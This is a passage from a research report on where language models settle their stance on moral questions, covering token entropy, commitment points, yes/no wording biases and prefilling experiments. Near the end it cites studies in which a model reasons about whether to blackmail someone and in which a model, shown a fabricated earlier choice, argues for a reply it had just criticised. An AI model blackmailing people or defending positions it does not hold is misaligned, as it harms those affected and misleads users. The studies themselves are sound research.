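On average, the outcome is more open where entropy is higher. At low-entropy stretches, the accuracy of continuations differed by 51 percentage points between correct and incorrect solutions, so the outcome already depended heavily on the preceding text. At high-entropy stretches, the difference was 23 points.

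But the first row also shows that the outcome can still be open when the next words are predictable. Two continuations typically agreed word for word for 29 tokens, yet 42% of continuations went on to a wrong answer. When Yeo and colleagues inserted a short cue to reconsider at the low-entropy stretches of other failed solutions, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 25.8%. The model would rarely have written the cue there itself, so this isn't a fork in the strict sense, but it shows that a different result can still be reached from a low-entropy stretch.

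Which tokens turn up as forks also depends on the search method and the task. On AIME problems, the most prominent forks in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) were variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "+", rather than connectives. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* looked for forks in judgements on whether two figures in company reports mean the same thing. It substituted other likely tokens at the positions with the highest entropy, and counted a position as a fork only if enough continuations reached a different final answer. After one kind of training, the frequent forks included "different", "not" and "no", which state or shape the verdict. After two other kinds, they were words like "but", "if" and "because".

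That search filters out synonyms, but its first step excludes low-entropy positions, so it never tries the alternatives there and can miss points of decision.

### Three constructed cases

None of these experiments compares entropy with stance on a moral or political question. But the distinction between a high-entropy token and a point of decision doesn't depend on such an experiment, because one can construct positions where entropy is a poor guide to how much the choice of token affects the stance.

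Suppose an answer on eating meat has reached "Cattle farming does", and the next token is "great", "serious", "severe", "major", "heavy", "considerable", "substantial" or "significant", each with a probability of 12.5%. The entropy is 3 bits. If the share of continuations taking each stance is the same after all eight words, the choice of word has no effect on the stance.

If an answer opens with "Yes" or "No" at 50% each, the opening token has 1 bit of entropy. That is a third of the entropy in the synonym example, but this token always fixes the stance.

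**A lopsided "Yes" or "No".** "Yes" has a probability of 97% and "No" has 3%, so the entropy is about 0.19 bits. The opening again fixes the stance, so an answer that starts with "No" still takes the opposite side from one that starts with "Yes".

What one wants to know is how much the token reveals about the stance. Information theory has a quantity for this, the mutual information:

I = H(stance) − Σ p(w) · H(stance after w)

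H(stance) is the entropy of the stance shares before the token, and the sum is their average entropy after it. The mutual information I can be anywhere from zero to the token entropy. The last row of the table uses the invented stance shares from the earlier example, where "There", "Yes" and "No" each leave some doubt about the stance.

| Case | Token entropy | Information about stance | Largest change in the share of "for" |
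|---|---|---|---|
| Eight synonyms | 3 bits | 0 | 0 points |
| "Yes" 50%, "No" 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50 points |
| "Yes" 97%, "No" 3% | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 97 points |
| "There", "Yes" or "No" | 1.20 bits | 0.47 bits | 54 points |

High entropy therefore isn't enough to identify a stance fork. Forks can also occur at low-entropy positions, though low entropy limits how often answers diverge there. In the lopsided case, two runs take different sides only about 6% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to start with high-entropy positions when trying to explain most of the disagreement between runs, and then test them by resampling.

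A truncation rule can remove a stance at a position with low entropy. A nucleus threshold of 0.95 keeps both tokens in the even case, but in the lopsided case "Yes" exceeds the threshold by itself, so the rule deletes "No" and with it every answer against the proposition. An entropy filter would discard the lopsided position. If the cut-off in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* is indeed 0.97 bits, a choice between two tokens passes only when the split is about 60 to 40 or more even. An opening with "Yes" at 70% and "No" at 30% would also fail.

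### The commitment point

A fork changes the odds of each stance, but it doesn't have to settle which stance the answer takes. The commitment point is the position after which resampling almost always gives the same stance. One can measure it as the earliest position from which at least 95% of continuations agree, provided this also holds at every later position in the answer. The 95% threshold is a convention, and checking it takes many samples, because even if the true share were 90%, thirty continuations would all agree about 4% of the time.

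An answer can pass several forks before it commits. Suppose the model writes "There is no agreement on this, but the suffering of farm animals is so great that eating meat is wrong." With invented numbers, the stance shares might develop like this:

| Last token written | For | Against | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| "There" | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| "but" | 45% | 25% | 30% |
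| "suffering" | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| "wrong" | 97% | 1% | 2% |

All four tokens change some share by more than 20 points, but only "wrong" is a commitment point. The opening moves the answer away from its final stance. With a looser criterion of 70%, "There" would look like a commitment to taking no position until "but" reversed that apparent commitment, so the requirement has to cover later token positions too.

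*Reasoning Pattern Matters* describes a real answer with this structure. The model was comparing two figures from a company report. It first had to choose between "transferred" and "financial" to interpret one figure, then between "2024" and "2023" to date the other, and finally between "different" and "consistent" to give its verdict. An answer can also commit without a fork if many small changes raise the share above 95%, as the gradual drift in the story-writing task suggests.

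A token's entropy doesn't show whether the answer has already committed to a stance. After the word "wrong", the next sentence might begin with "Farms", "Animals", "Most" or "People" without reopening the question. If each has a probability of 1/4, the entropy at that token is 2 bits.

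## Whether an opening "Yes" or "No" is the stance

According to Premise 2, the forks for a moral or political stance come early in the answer, typically at the opening token. This is trivially true if the question about eating meat ends with "Answer only yes or no", because the opening token is then the whole answer. Much of the research on the moral and political positions of language models uses prompts like that, or prompts that ask for a single letter. The premise is less clearly true when the prompt doesn't restrict how the answer begins.

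### Stances read from a single token

One of the first large surveys of moral positions in language models classified written answers instead of relying on the opening token. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 687 unambiguous scenarios (should I stop for a pedestrian?) and 680 ambiguous ones (should I tell a white lie?). They sampled answers to several wordings of each question and used rules to match each answer to one of two actions. They defined the probability of an action as the combined probability of all answers that express it, which is also how this report defines a stance share. Most models chose the commonsense action in the unambiguous scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in the unambiguous scenarios because their answers changed with the wording of the question.

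Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly is cheaper, since it takes one run of the model and no sampling. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, did this with questions from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates. They added up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes" among the ten most likely tokens, did the same for "no", and calculated:

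p_yes = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no"))

The formula leaves out every opening except "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 3%, "no" has 1%, and the other 96% goes to tokens such as "As" or "There", then p_yes is 75%, even though only one answer in 25 would begin with either word.

A slight change in wording can also change which of the two answers is more probable. Haller and colleagues compared two paraphrases of the statement that someone who isn't guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures. One referred to "innocent individuals" and the other to a person who has committed no crime. When asked whether it agreed, Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to one and "yes" to the other, though it is hard to see a political difference between them.

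To stabilize the answers, they showed the models 60 questions with a real Swiss politician's answers and asked for that politician's answer to another question. This helped, but the base version of OLMo 7B favoured "no" in all 1,222 predictions, regardless of the politician or the question. It didn't do this when the prompt contained fewer examples. Someone who saw only one of these near-certain "no" predictions could easily have mistaken it for a firm position.

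### Opposite answers that begin alike

Even when a prompt fixes where the stance must appear, the model may choose between agreement and disagreement one token later. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked models to rate twelve health claims, for example that 5G networks damage human DNA. The models had to fill in a short form whose first field, "stance", took one of seven labels from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", followed by fields for confidence and reasoning. In two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qi and Lerman read the next-token distribution at the point where the label begins.

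The two most opposed labels share their first token, "Strongly". Qi and Lerman therefore also read the distribution after that token and multiplied:

p("Strongly Agree") = p("Strongly") × p("Agree" after "Strongly")

An example with invented numbers shows why this is necessary. Suppose the first token is "Strongly" with a probability of 80%, "Disagree" with 12% and "Neutral" with 8%, and that "Strongly" is followed by "Disagree" 75% of the time and "Agree" 25% of the time. The stance shares are then 20% for, 72% against and 8% no commitment. From the first token's probabilities alone, we could tell only that the "for" share is between 0% and 80%. The decisive fork is at the second token, where drawing "Agree" after "Strongly" raises the "for" share from 25% to 100%.

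"Somewhat" also begins two opposed labels, but Qi and Lerman treat it as if it didn't. Their entropy figures may contain a related error. They divide the entropy of the seven labels by its maximum, log₂ 7, and report that the result rarely falls below about 0.35, even when a model is fully committed to one label. They attribute this to small probabilities left on the other labels. But two equally likely labels have an entropy of 1 bit, which is 0.356 of the maximum, so the floor looks more like the result of two labels that their program failed to separate, though it's unclear which two.

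Ordinary sentences have the same property. "I think it is wrong" and "I think it is fine" share their first four words, and "Eating meat is wrong" shares its first three with "Eating meat is not wrong". When answers open like this, premise 2 can hold only in a weaker form, where the fork comes a few tokens into the answer instead of at the opening token.

### When the text disagrees with the first token

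Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested directly whether the first token reveals the position an answer goes on to take. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, each with lettered options. For each question, they recorded the option letter with the highest probability at the first position. They also had the model write a full answer with greedy decoding, and used a trained classifier to determine which option the answer chose or whether it refused. The classifier was right on 99% of the test answers. They ran each question ten times with the options in different orders.

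For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first-token method and the model's text disagreed in 66.2% of cases. Larger versions did better, with 13.3% disagreement for the 70B version. Refusals account for much of the disagreement. In its text, the 7B model refused to answer up to 51.4% of the questions, while the first-token method always picked a letter. But refusals can't explain all of it, because at least 15% of the time the 7B model's text gave a different opinion from the one its most probable letter stood for. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for most of them but didn't eliminate it.

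The letter probabilities were also easy to distort. When the prompt included a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", C was the most probable letter in about 85% of the 70B model's cases, compared with 32.1% when the prompt had the instruction to start with a letter but no sample. Even with the sample, the choices in the model's full text were spread much more evenly.

These results show that an answer can open without choosing between the options. An opening apology may settle that the answer will be a refusal, but "Sure" leaves the choice of an option for later. The results don't show that models write "C" and then argue for option A. When an answer begins "Sure! Based on the information provided", the researchers read the probability of a letter that the model didn't write. It is only the letter the model would most likely have written if it had been forced to open with one.

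The meat question shows how misleading the first position can then be. With the earlier probabilities at T = 1, "Yes" has 73% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If answers that open with "There" instead end up against the proposition 40% of the time and for it 10% of the time, the stance shares become 29% for, 35% against and 36% no commitment. Comparing only "Yes" with "No" would then suggest that the model mostly calls eating meat wrong, although more of its answers deny this than assert it.

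In an appendix to the study, answers at higher temperatures were less consistent, but refusals and mismatches were both rarer. Temperature doesn't change which letter is most probable, so the drop in mismatches must have come from the text. A plausible explanation is that for some questions, the greedy answer is a refusal but other fairly likely answers give an opinion. Sampling sometimes produces one of these, and an opinion can match the most probable letter more often than a refusal can. If so, temperature affected the stance itself by moving some answers out of "no commitment".

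The full text was more consistent than the first token across the ten orders in five of the six models. This comparison slightly overstates the text's consistency, since a model that refuses a question all ten times counts as perfectly consistent.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by a largely overlapping team, used exam questions from MMLU. It found that in models whose first token often disagreed with their text, the text was more robust. Adding options such as "Refuse" and "I do not know" changed the first-token choice on up to nearly 70% of the questions, far more often than it changed the choice in the text. The first token was also often just formatting. Llama 2 models began with a space, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before giving a letter. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma helped slightly, but the text remained more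 robust.

Most of these questions test knowledge, but 895 belong to a category called "moral scenarios". Llama-2-7B-Chat refused in its text to answer any of these, but the first-token method would still have recorded a moral judgment for each one.

All these models are from 2023 or 2024. Newer ones follow formatting instructions better, so repeating the test with single-letter prompts would probably show less disagreement. The results may still apply to open questions, because the prompt "Answer and explain" doesn't require the verdict to come first.

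### What else influences a "Yes" or "No"

Even when a model opens with "Yes" or "No", the word could depend on something other than the model's position on the question. Huang designed an experiment on moral dilemmas to measure this. He ran 1.35 million trials with ten models in 23 configurations, which differ in how much the model may reason before answering. Because some models refused the two dilemmas about veterinary care, the main comparisons use the other 18. The number of trials makes the estimates precise for these dilemmas, but 18 dilemmas are a small sample of moral questions.

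The basic test is to ask whether the model approves of an action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes the same action. A model with a settled position should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. If a model answers "no" 90% of the time to both "Do you approve of eating meat?" and "Do you oppose eating meat?", someone who asked only the first question would conclude that it strongly opposes eating meat, and someone who asked only the second would conclude the opposite.

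Two numbers separate the position from the pull of the word. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the action when "yes" is the favourable answer, and p₋ the share that favour it when "no" is. Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

z estimates the stance, and b measures the pull towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative). In the example, p₊ is 10% and p₋ is 90%, so z is 0 and b is −0.8. All the apparent conviction comes from the word.

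The order of the two words in the prompt may also matter, so Huang used both "yes or no" and "no or yes". The average of the two values of b is the effect of the word itself, and half their difference is the effect of its position in the prompt.

The largest effect was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off. With "yes" printed first, b was −0.91, so on average the model answered "no" at least 91% of the time whether the question was about approving or opposing. The model's tendency to choose the word "no" accounts for −0.70 of this, and its tendency to choose the last option accounts for −0.21. With "no" printed first, these tendencies oppose each other and b is −0.49. Huang's program couldn't classify about 19% of this model's answers as a plain "yes" or "no", so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

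Answering "no" to both questions isn't necessarily contradictory, because one can neither approve of something nor oppose it. To test whether neutrality explained such answers, Huang replaced the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no", and varied which letter stood for which verdict. A neutral model should keep choosing whichever letter means "no". Sonnet 4.5 had no detectable preference for either verdict (+0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1), but it favoured the letter B by about 0.40, whichever verdict B stood for. Only 11 dilemmas had enough readable answers for this comparison, but it suggests that the original preference for "no" came from the word itself rather than from neutrality.

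*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found a tendency to say "no" in several models, tested in English, German and Polish. People who take surveys tend to agree with statements whatever they believe, but the models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement. Claude Sonnet 5, however, leaned towards "yes" in Huang's experiment.

A yes/no test can miss a bias because "yes" is both a word and a verdict, so a pull away from the word can cancel a pull towards the verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna is an example. With reasoning turned off, its b was only −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. But with letters in place of the words, it chose the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, or +0.42 on the scale from −1 to 1, although half the questions asked about approval and half about opposition. Huang calls this effect verdict attachment. It also appeared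 with other pairs of labels, such as 1 and 2, or plus and minus signs.

The supplement weakens this result considerably. Huang repeated the test with the question rewritten so that "yes" meant taking the action in one version and taking the alternative in the other, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with no value distinguishable from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared in its place. The +0.42 therefore describes this model only under one way of asking.

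There is much stronger evidence that answers depend on form in some way. Even after correction for the large number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations had at least one clear pull. Reasoning before the answer reduced some pulls but not others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's b by 0.70 towards zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its b hardly changed, so the yes/no test alone would not have shown the improvement.

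Resampling only one question would not reveal any of these pulls. When Huang repeated identical prompts about two weeks apart, Sonnet 4.5's answers agreed 98.8% of the time and Luna's agreed 85.6% of the time. By that measure Sonnet 4.5 has the firmer position, but it is also the model whose "no" depended least on what the question asked.

### How the leaning and the wording add up

Huang summarizes these effects in a formula for the probability that a forced answer favours the action:

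p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

θ is the model's leaning, which Huang measured without any yes/no questions. In 24 versions of a rating task, the model scored how acceptable the action and its alternative were. The average difference between the two scores is θ, which runs from −1 to 1. The second parameter, m, is how far the form of the question shifts the answer, with a plus sign when "yes" favours the action and a minus sign when "no" does. The third, s, is the width of the switch between verdicts.

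If only two answers are possible, the argument of σ is the logit gap between them at temperature 1. The formula splits this gap at the opening token into the model's leaning, θ/s, and the effect of the wording, ±m/s. The table applies the formula to the meat question for a model with a pull towards "no", using invented values of m = −0.3 and s = 0.2.

| Leaning in favour of eating meat (θ) | "Yes" to "Do you approve?" | "No" to "Do you oppose?" | Difference |
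|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 82% | 64 points |
| 0.3 | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.6% | 7 points |

Both middle columns give the share of answers that favour eating meat, so without the pull they would be equal. The wording matters most when the model is close to a tie and hardly at all when it leans strongly to one side. Huang saw the same pattern across his dilemmas. A model can therefore look unbiased because it leaned strongly to one side on most of the test questions. Gemini 3 Flash is an example, since only three of the 18 dilemmas were near a tie for it and, according to the fit, its small average bias results from two larger pulls in opposite directions.

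The formula predicts averages better than single cases. Huang fitted it to the original dilemmas for Claude Haiku 4.5 and then predicted the results for ten new ones. The predicted average pull of the word was −0.44, and the observed average was −0.49. For individual dilemmas, however, the correlation between predictions and results was only 0.20, so the formula is unlikely to predict reliably how a particular model will answer the meat question.

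Huang ran all these trials at temperature 1, so they don't test the effect of temperature directly. But the formula implies that, for a one-word answer, temperature divides the whole logit gap, which becomes (θ ± m)/(s·T). It therefore scales the effects of the leaning and the wording equally. For the model in the table with a slight leaning of 0.1 in favour of eating meat, 27% of answers to "Do you approve?" favour eating meat at T = 1, against 88% of answers to "Do you oppose?". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 should make each answer more repeatable and widen the contradiction between them, changing these shares to 12% and 98%. With greedy decoding, the model should say "no" to both questions every time.

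This works only if s and T are separate quantities, and there is some evidence that they are. Huang compared the sampled answers from two open-weight models with the probabilities behind them. The effective temperature was close to the actual setting of 1 (1.00 for Nemotron and 0.90 for Qwen), while s was between 0.27 and 0.30. When he turned on reasoning, s fell by about half. So s describes how sharply the model's scores respond to its leaning, and T is applied to those scores afterwards.

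### Decisions without a "Yes" or "No"

In the free-text part of the experiment, the instructions prohibited answering with "yes", "no" or a letter. If the stance depended on an opening "Yes" or "No", removing those words should have changed the results substantially.

A model's stance can be stable even without a "Yes" or "No" in the answer. The decisions that the judge models extracted from the text followed the leaning θ from the separate ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the 21 configurations tested. Their correlation with z, the stance that remains after the pulls in the yes/no answers cancel, was also 0.87. The three methods largely agree on which way a model leans on each dilemma.

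A correlation compares only the pattern across dilemmas. If a model favoured the harmful but beneficial course more often in free text than in its ratings, by the same amount in every dilemma, the correlation would stay high. The models may also have seen these well-known dilemmas in training, which would make agreement between formats more likely. The free-text answers also don't show where the model commits to a decision, because nobody resampled them token by token. In "I would report him to the police", the model could commit at "report", or the decision could have been practically certain before the first word.

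### Deciding the text and expressing a judgment

An opening "Yes" or "No" determines the text that follows if it is a forking token for the stance. It expresses a settled judgment if the model switches to the opposite word when the question is reversed and keeps the same word when the question is rephrased. A token can have either property without the other. Resampling tests for the first, and reversing or rephrasing the question tests for the second.

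Sonnet 4.5's "no" clearly fails the rewording test. We don't know whether it would decide the stance of a longer text, because the prompts allowed only one word. Suppose it would, and that the model had the same tendency to answer "no" on the meat question. Asked whether it approves of eating meat, the model would open with "No" and explain why eating meat is wrong. Asked whether it opposes eating meat, it would open with "No" and defend the practice. Both essays could be coherent, and the opening token would determine the stance of each, but a reader couldn't learn the model's position from either one.

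The opening token can also vary while the stance stays the same. If nearly all answers call eating meat wrong, whether they open with "Yes", "There" or "I", the judgment is already settled and does not depend on the opening token. A model that has a strong view but often begins with background information would behave like this.

A confident distribution at the stance token doesn't prove that the judgment is settled either. After recording each model's rating of a health claim, Qi and Lerman presented a counter-claim attributed to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, then asked for a new rating. Measures based on the entropy at the stance token were only weakly related to how far the rating moved. The correlation was 0.18 in Qwen for the gap between the model's stated confidence and its certainty at that token, and 0.19 in Llama for the change in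 entropy. Each accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and even these weak relationships are uncertain because the 192 data points per model come from only twelve claims.

Premise 2 requires only that early tokens decide the text, so the biases Huang measured don't count against it. The mismatches in *My Answer is C* are a better objection, since they come from answers that begin without choosing an option. For open questions, the premise is safest as a claim about the first token that distinguishes the stances. That token may be the opening "Yes", the word after "Strongly" or the adjective in "I think it is wrong".

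The biases affect how likely each opening word is, and so whether a threshold removes it. Which stance disappears with the word depends on how the question is phrased. Removing an unlikely "No" removes answers that defend eating meat if the question is "Is it wrong to eat meat?", but answers that condemn it if the question is "Is it acceptable to eat meat?"

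## What is settled before the opening word and what stays open after it

According to premise 3, the stance is nearly fixed once an answer has passed its fork. This is easily confused with the claim that the wording is nearly fixed. Chatbots often give similar-sounding answers to the same question, but most measurements of that similarity concern words rather than positions.

### Few wordings or few stances

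Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how many ways a text could continue. If H is the total entropy of a whole answer in bits and N is its length in tokens, the branching factor is:

B = 2^(H/N)

A branching factor of 3 means that the model's next-token distribution is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

Yang and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with aligned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and act as assistants. In the Llama families, the base model's branching factor was typically two to five times the aligned model's. The gap was largest at the start of an answer, where the base model's could be 12 and the aligned model's 1.2. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and prompts made of random characters, but no questions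 about moral or political positions. They sampled answers at T = 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9 and calculated entropy only over the tokens that survive the threshold, so unlikely alternatives don't count.

The branching factor doesn't measure how uncertain an answer's stance is. Over 200 tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to 1.2^200, or about seven million billion, equally likely answers, and all of them could call eating meat wrong. If an answer instead opens with "Yes" or "No" at 50% each and every later token is certain, only two answers are possible. The branching factor over 200 tokens is then 1.003, although "for" and "against" are equally likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for whether two different wordings have the same meaning.

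The paper's exam results show that the branching factor predicts outcomes only loosely. The paper predicts that aligned models will be insensitive to sampling settings, since few probable tokens are left to remove. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fits this prediction, as its accuracy on science questions fell only from 78.5% to 75.9% between the mildest and the most random setting. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also aligned, fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, a relative drop of about 20% and twice the limit that the paper gives as typical for aligned models.

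The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, but this seems to happen simply because the model has more text to continue from. It falls even when the prompt consists of random characters and there is no position to commit to, so the decline alone doesn't show that a model is committing to one. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply and then declined again as the model continued, in both base and aligned models.

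In an experiment that seems to directly support premise 3, they cut a reasoning model's exam answers at the 25th or the 200th token, had the model write new endings, and found that accuracy dropped, especially after the later cut. They concluded that the model was locked into a path and that late departures from it cause errors. But if the beginnings are ordinary samples and the new endings use the same settings, each spliced text is also an ordinary sample, so average accuracy should be the same wherever the cut is. The drop must come from something else, perhaps how they selected the beginnings.

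The same reasoning applies to stance shares. Averaged over many answers, the share of "for" is the same at every position, but the shares for individual answers move towards 0% or 100% as the text continues. A natural measure of what an opening settles is therefore how often two continuations of it take different stances. In the invented meat example with "There", "Yes" and "No", two complete answers disagree 61% of the time. Two answers that share a sampled opening token still disagree 38% of the time on average, so most of the disagreement arises after the opening, even though the opening is a fork.

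### What tuning changes in the first words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an aligned model answer 1,000 instructions with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the corresponding base model the text so far and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. For Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, both models ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions, and the aligned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The differences were concentrated early in the answers.

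Lin and colleagues describe the tokens that changed most as largely stylistic, with examples including "Thank", "Hello", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about dog breeds, these words affect only the style. But in an answer to a moral question, "sorry" and "cannot" can begin a refusal, and "However" can introduce the opposing argument, so some of these tokens may well determine whether the answer commits to a stance at all.

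The study gives premise 3 some indirect support. Given the aligned model's words up to each position, the base model mostly ranked the same continuation first. But averaging over positions obscures possible forks. At 7.8% of positions, the aligned model's token was outside the base model's top three. That is about 23 positions in a 300-token answer, and any of them could be a fork.

Yang and colleagues tested whether an assistant-like beginning is enough to narrow the range of text a base model produces. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but wherever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words such as "Sure" steer a base model toward a narrow set of continuations that it could already produce.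 The test doesn't isolate the effect of the opening, because the inserted words could come anywhere and always came where the base model was uncertain. It also doesn't show which side the text takes, since "Sure" can make the next hundred words more predictable in style without settling whether the answer approves of eating meat.

### Why a text follows its opening

A language model learned to continue text from human writing, in which an essay that begins "Yes" rarely goes on to argue for "no". Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation between an opening w and the stance that follows:

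p(for | w) / p(against | w) = [p(for) / p(against)] × [p(w | for) / p(w | against)]

The left side is the odds of "for" over "against" once the answer has opened with w. The last factor compares how common the opening is among answers of each kind. In the meat example, the odds before any token are 2.3 to 1, and the openings change them as follows:

| Opening token | Share of "for" answers that begin with it | Share of "against" answers that begin with it | Odds of "for" over "against" afterwards |
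|---|---|---|---|
| "There" | 37% | 44% | 2 to 1 |
| "Yes" | 62% | 6% | 22.5 to 1 |
| "No" | 1% | 50% | 1 to 17 |

An opening settles which side an answer takes only if answers on the other side rarely start with it. "There" begins many answers on both sides, so it hardly changes the odds. The same comparison gives a rough estimate of what some less clear-cut openings would do.

When the question is whether eating meat is wrong, few answers that defend it would begin with "Yes, but", so that opening makes "against" unlikely. It does much less to separate "for" from "no commitment". "Yes, but most people have never had to think about it" keeps the verdict, while "Yes, but only if the animals lived in cages" withdraws much of it, and a strict coder would no longer count the answer as "for". The stance then depends on the word "only", several tokens after the opening, and on the coding rule.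 Judge models are also least reliable at the boundary between "for" and "no commitment", as Huang's coding of moral dilemmas showed.

Opening with "It depends" leaves more open. The answer may only list conditions for eating meat, or it may add that they aren't met for most people in rich countries, which takes a side. A coder who reads only the first sentence would class both answers as no commitment.

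An answer that surveys both sides and gives its verdict in the last paragraph is the hardest case for premise 2, and it makes premise 3 true but nearly useless. If the commitment point is at token 350 of 400, the stance is fixed afterwards, but a truncation rule could have influenced it at any of the first 350 tokens. Alternatively, the verdict may have been 98% likely from the start, and the survey only a format. The two kinds of answer can have identical text up to the last paragraph, so telling them apart requires resampling from the middle of the survey.

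Finally, an answer can reverse itself, as in "Yes. Animals suffer for it. On reflection, though, that is an objection to bad farms, so no." If 3% of the answers that begin with "Yes" end like this, "Yes" can still meet the 95% criterion for a commitment point, so some answers can change sides even after that point.

### Experiments that fix the beginning

The direct test of premise 3 is to start the model's answer with "Yes" (called prefilling), let the model continue many times, and code the stances. For common openings, prefilling is unnecessary because sorting ordinary sampled answers by their first token gives the same share of each stance after a given opening. With 200 saved answers and a 9% probability of "No", about 18 would begin with "No". If 85% of these were against, the standard error would be about eight percentage points, which is small enough to tell a binding opening from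 a weak one.

The answers collected for *Persona Perspectives* (2026) would suit this kind of sorting. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B open questions about controversial claims and told it of controversial actions that the user wanted to take. They sampled ten answers to each item, and a judge model rated every answer as affirming, ambivalent or denying. They also put the items to the model in a yes/no format. Comparing the two formats shows how the format affects the position, but it doesn't hold the first word of an open answer constant.

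*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does control the beginning. The researchers insert a passage that favours either the option the model naturally prefers or the alternative. They place it in the model's reasoning, its reply or an earlier turn, and record whether the model complies, resists or detects the tampering. One of the questions, whether to drink from a ceramic mug or a glass tumbler, is not a moral one, but the design would work for the meat question. Only passages that oppose the model's preference give evidence about premise 3, because a model that prefers the mug might have chosen it without a passage in its favour.

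*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses a related method with moral dilemmas. The model receives a fabricated record showing that it earlier chose a rating other than its most common one, and it has to justify that rating. The fabricated rating can be one that the model gives in only slightly more than 1 in 10,000 runs. Unlike an opening "Yes", however, the rating comes with an instruction to justify it, which is itself a reason for the model to defend it.

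Other experiments suggest that a model keeps to a stated choice only under certain conditions. In a pilot for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 chose between two chatbot replies and was then told that it had preferred the other one. It objected in 99 of 100 cases, which is unsurprising because its real choice was still visible in the conversation. In one case where its initial preference was weak, it accepted the switch and argued for the reply it had just criticized.

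*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tend to stick to an earlier answer when they can see it and it is their own. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. The model then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. So seeing an answer in the text isn't enough to make a model stick to it. An opening "Yes" is part of the model's own reply, where the pull towards consistency is probably stronger than in either experiment.

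The effect of inserted text also depends on how probable that text is for the model. *Thought Branches* compares two ways of inserting a sentence, such as an expression of doubt, into a model's reasoning about whether to blackmail someone or whether to report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other contexts barely changed what the model did. Sentences that the same model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. A sentence that doesn't fit the preceding text often has no effect, or the model soon overrides it.

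An inserted "No" and a sampled one give the same odds for what follows if the text is the same, because the model computes the next distribution from the text alone. The result suggests that improbable text constrains what follows less, whoever wrote it. If that holds for single tokens, a "No" with a probability of 1% may lead to the opposite stance less reliably than one with a probability of 30%, because the model more often returns to its usual position. The tokens that truncation rules remove would then be weaker forks than the ones researchers find by resampling probable alternatives. This is only a conjecture, though, because a whole handwritten sentence is usually far less probable than 1%.

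### When the model has reasoned first

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before the visible answer, so a model may have reached its decision hundreds of tokens before it writes the opening "Yes".

*Thought Branches* used a yes/no experiment to distinguish sentences that influence a decision from those that only report it. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for an IT job and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. The researchers used eight prompts on which its answers varied, with "yes" at 46% on average. For each résumé, they generated 500 reasoning traces, resampled once from the start of every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their effects. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" coincided with a "no" in 99% of cases but had a minuscule causal effect, because the preceding reasoning had already determined the answer. Remarks that the candidate's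 earlier job was more senior did push the decision towards "no".

The same may be true of the meat question. Suppose that 70% of a model's reasoning traces make "Yes" 99% likely as the opening of the visible answer, and the other 30% make "No" 99% likely. Resampling only the visible answer after a fixed trace will almost always give the same opening, while resampling from the question will give a split of about 70 to 30. The fork is in the reasoning, so a threshold applied at the visible "Yes" would remove almost nothing.

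*Thought Anchors* gives the most detailed picture of where such decisions can occur. The researchers chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences, and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. They measured a sentence's importance by comparing the final answers reached after it with those reached when the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations, which often followed from a plan already made.

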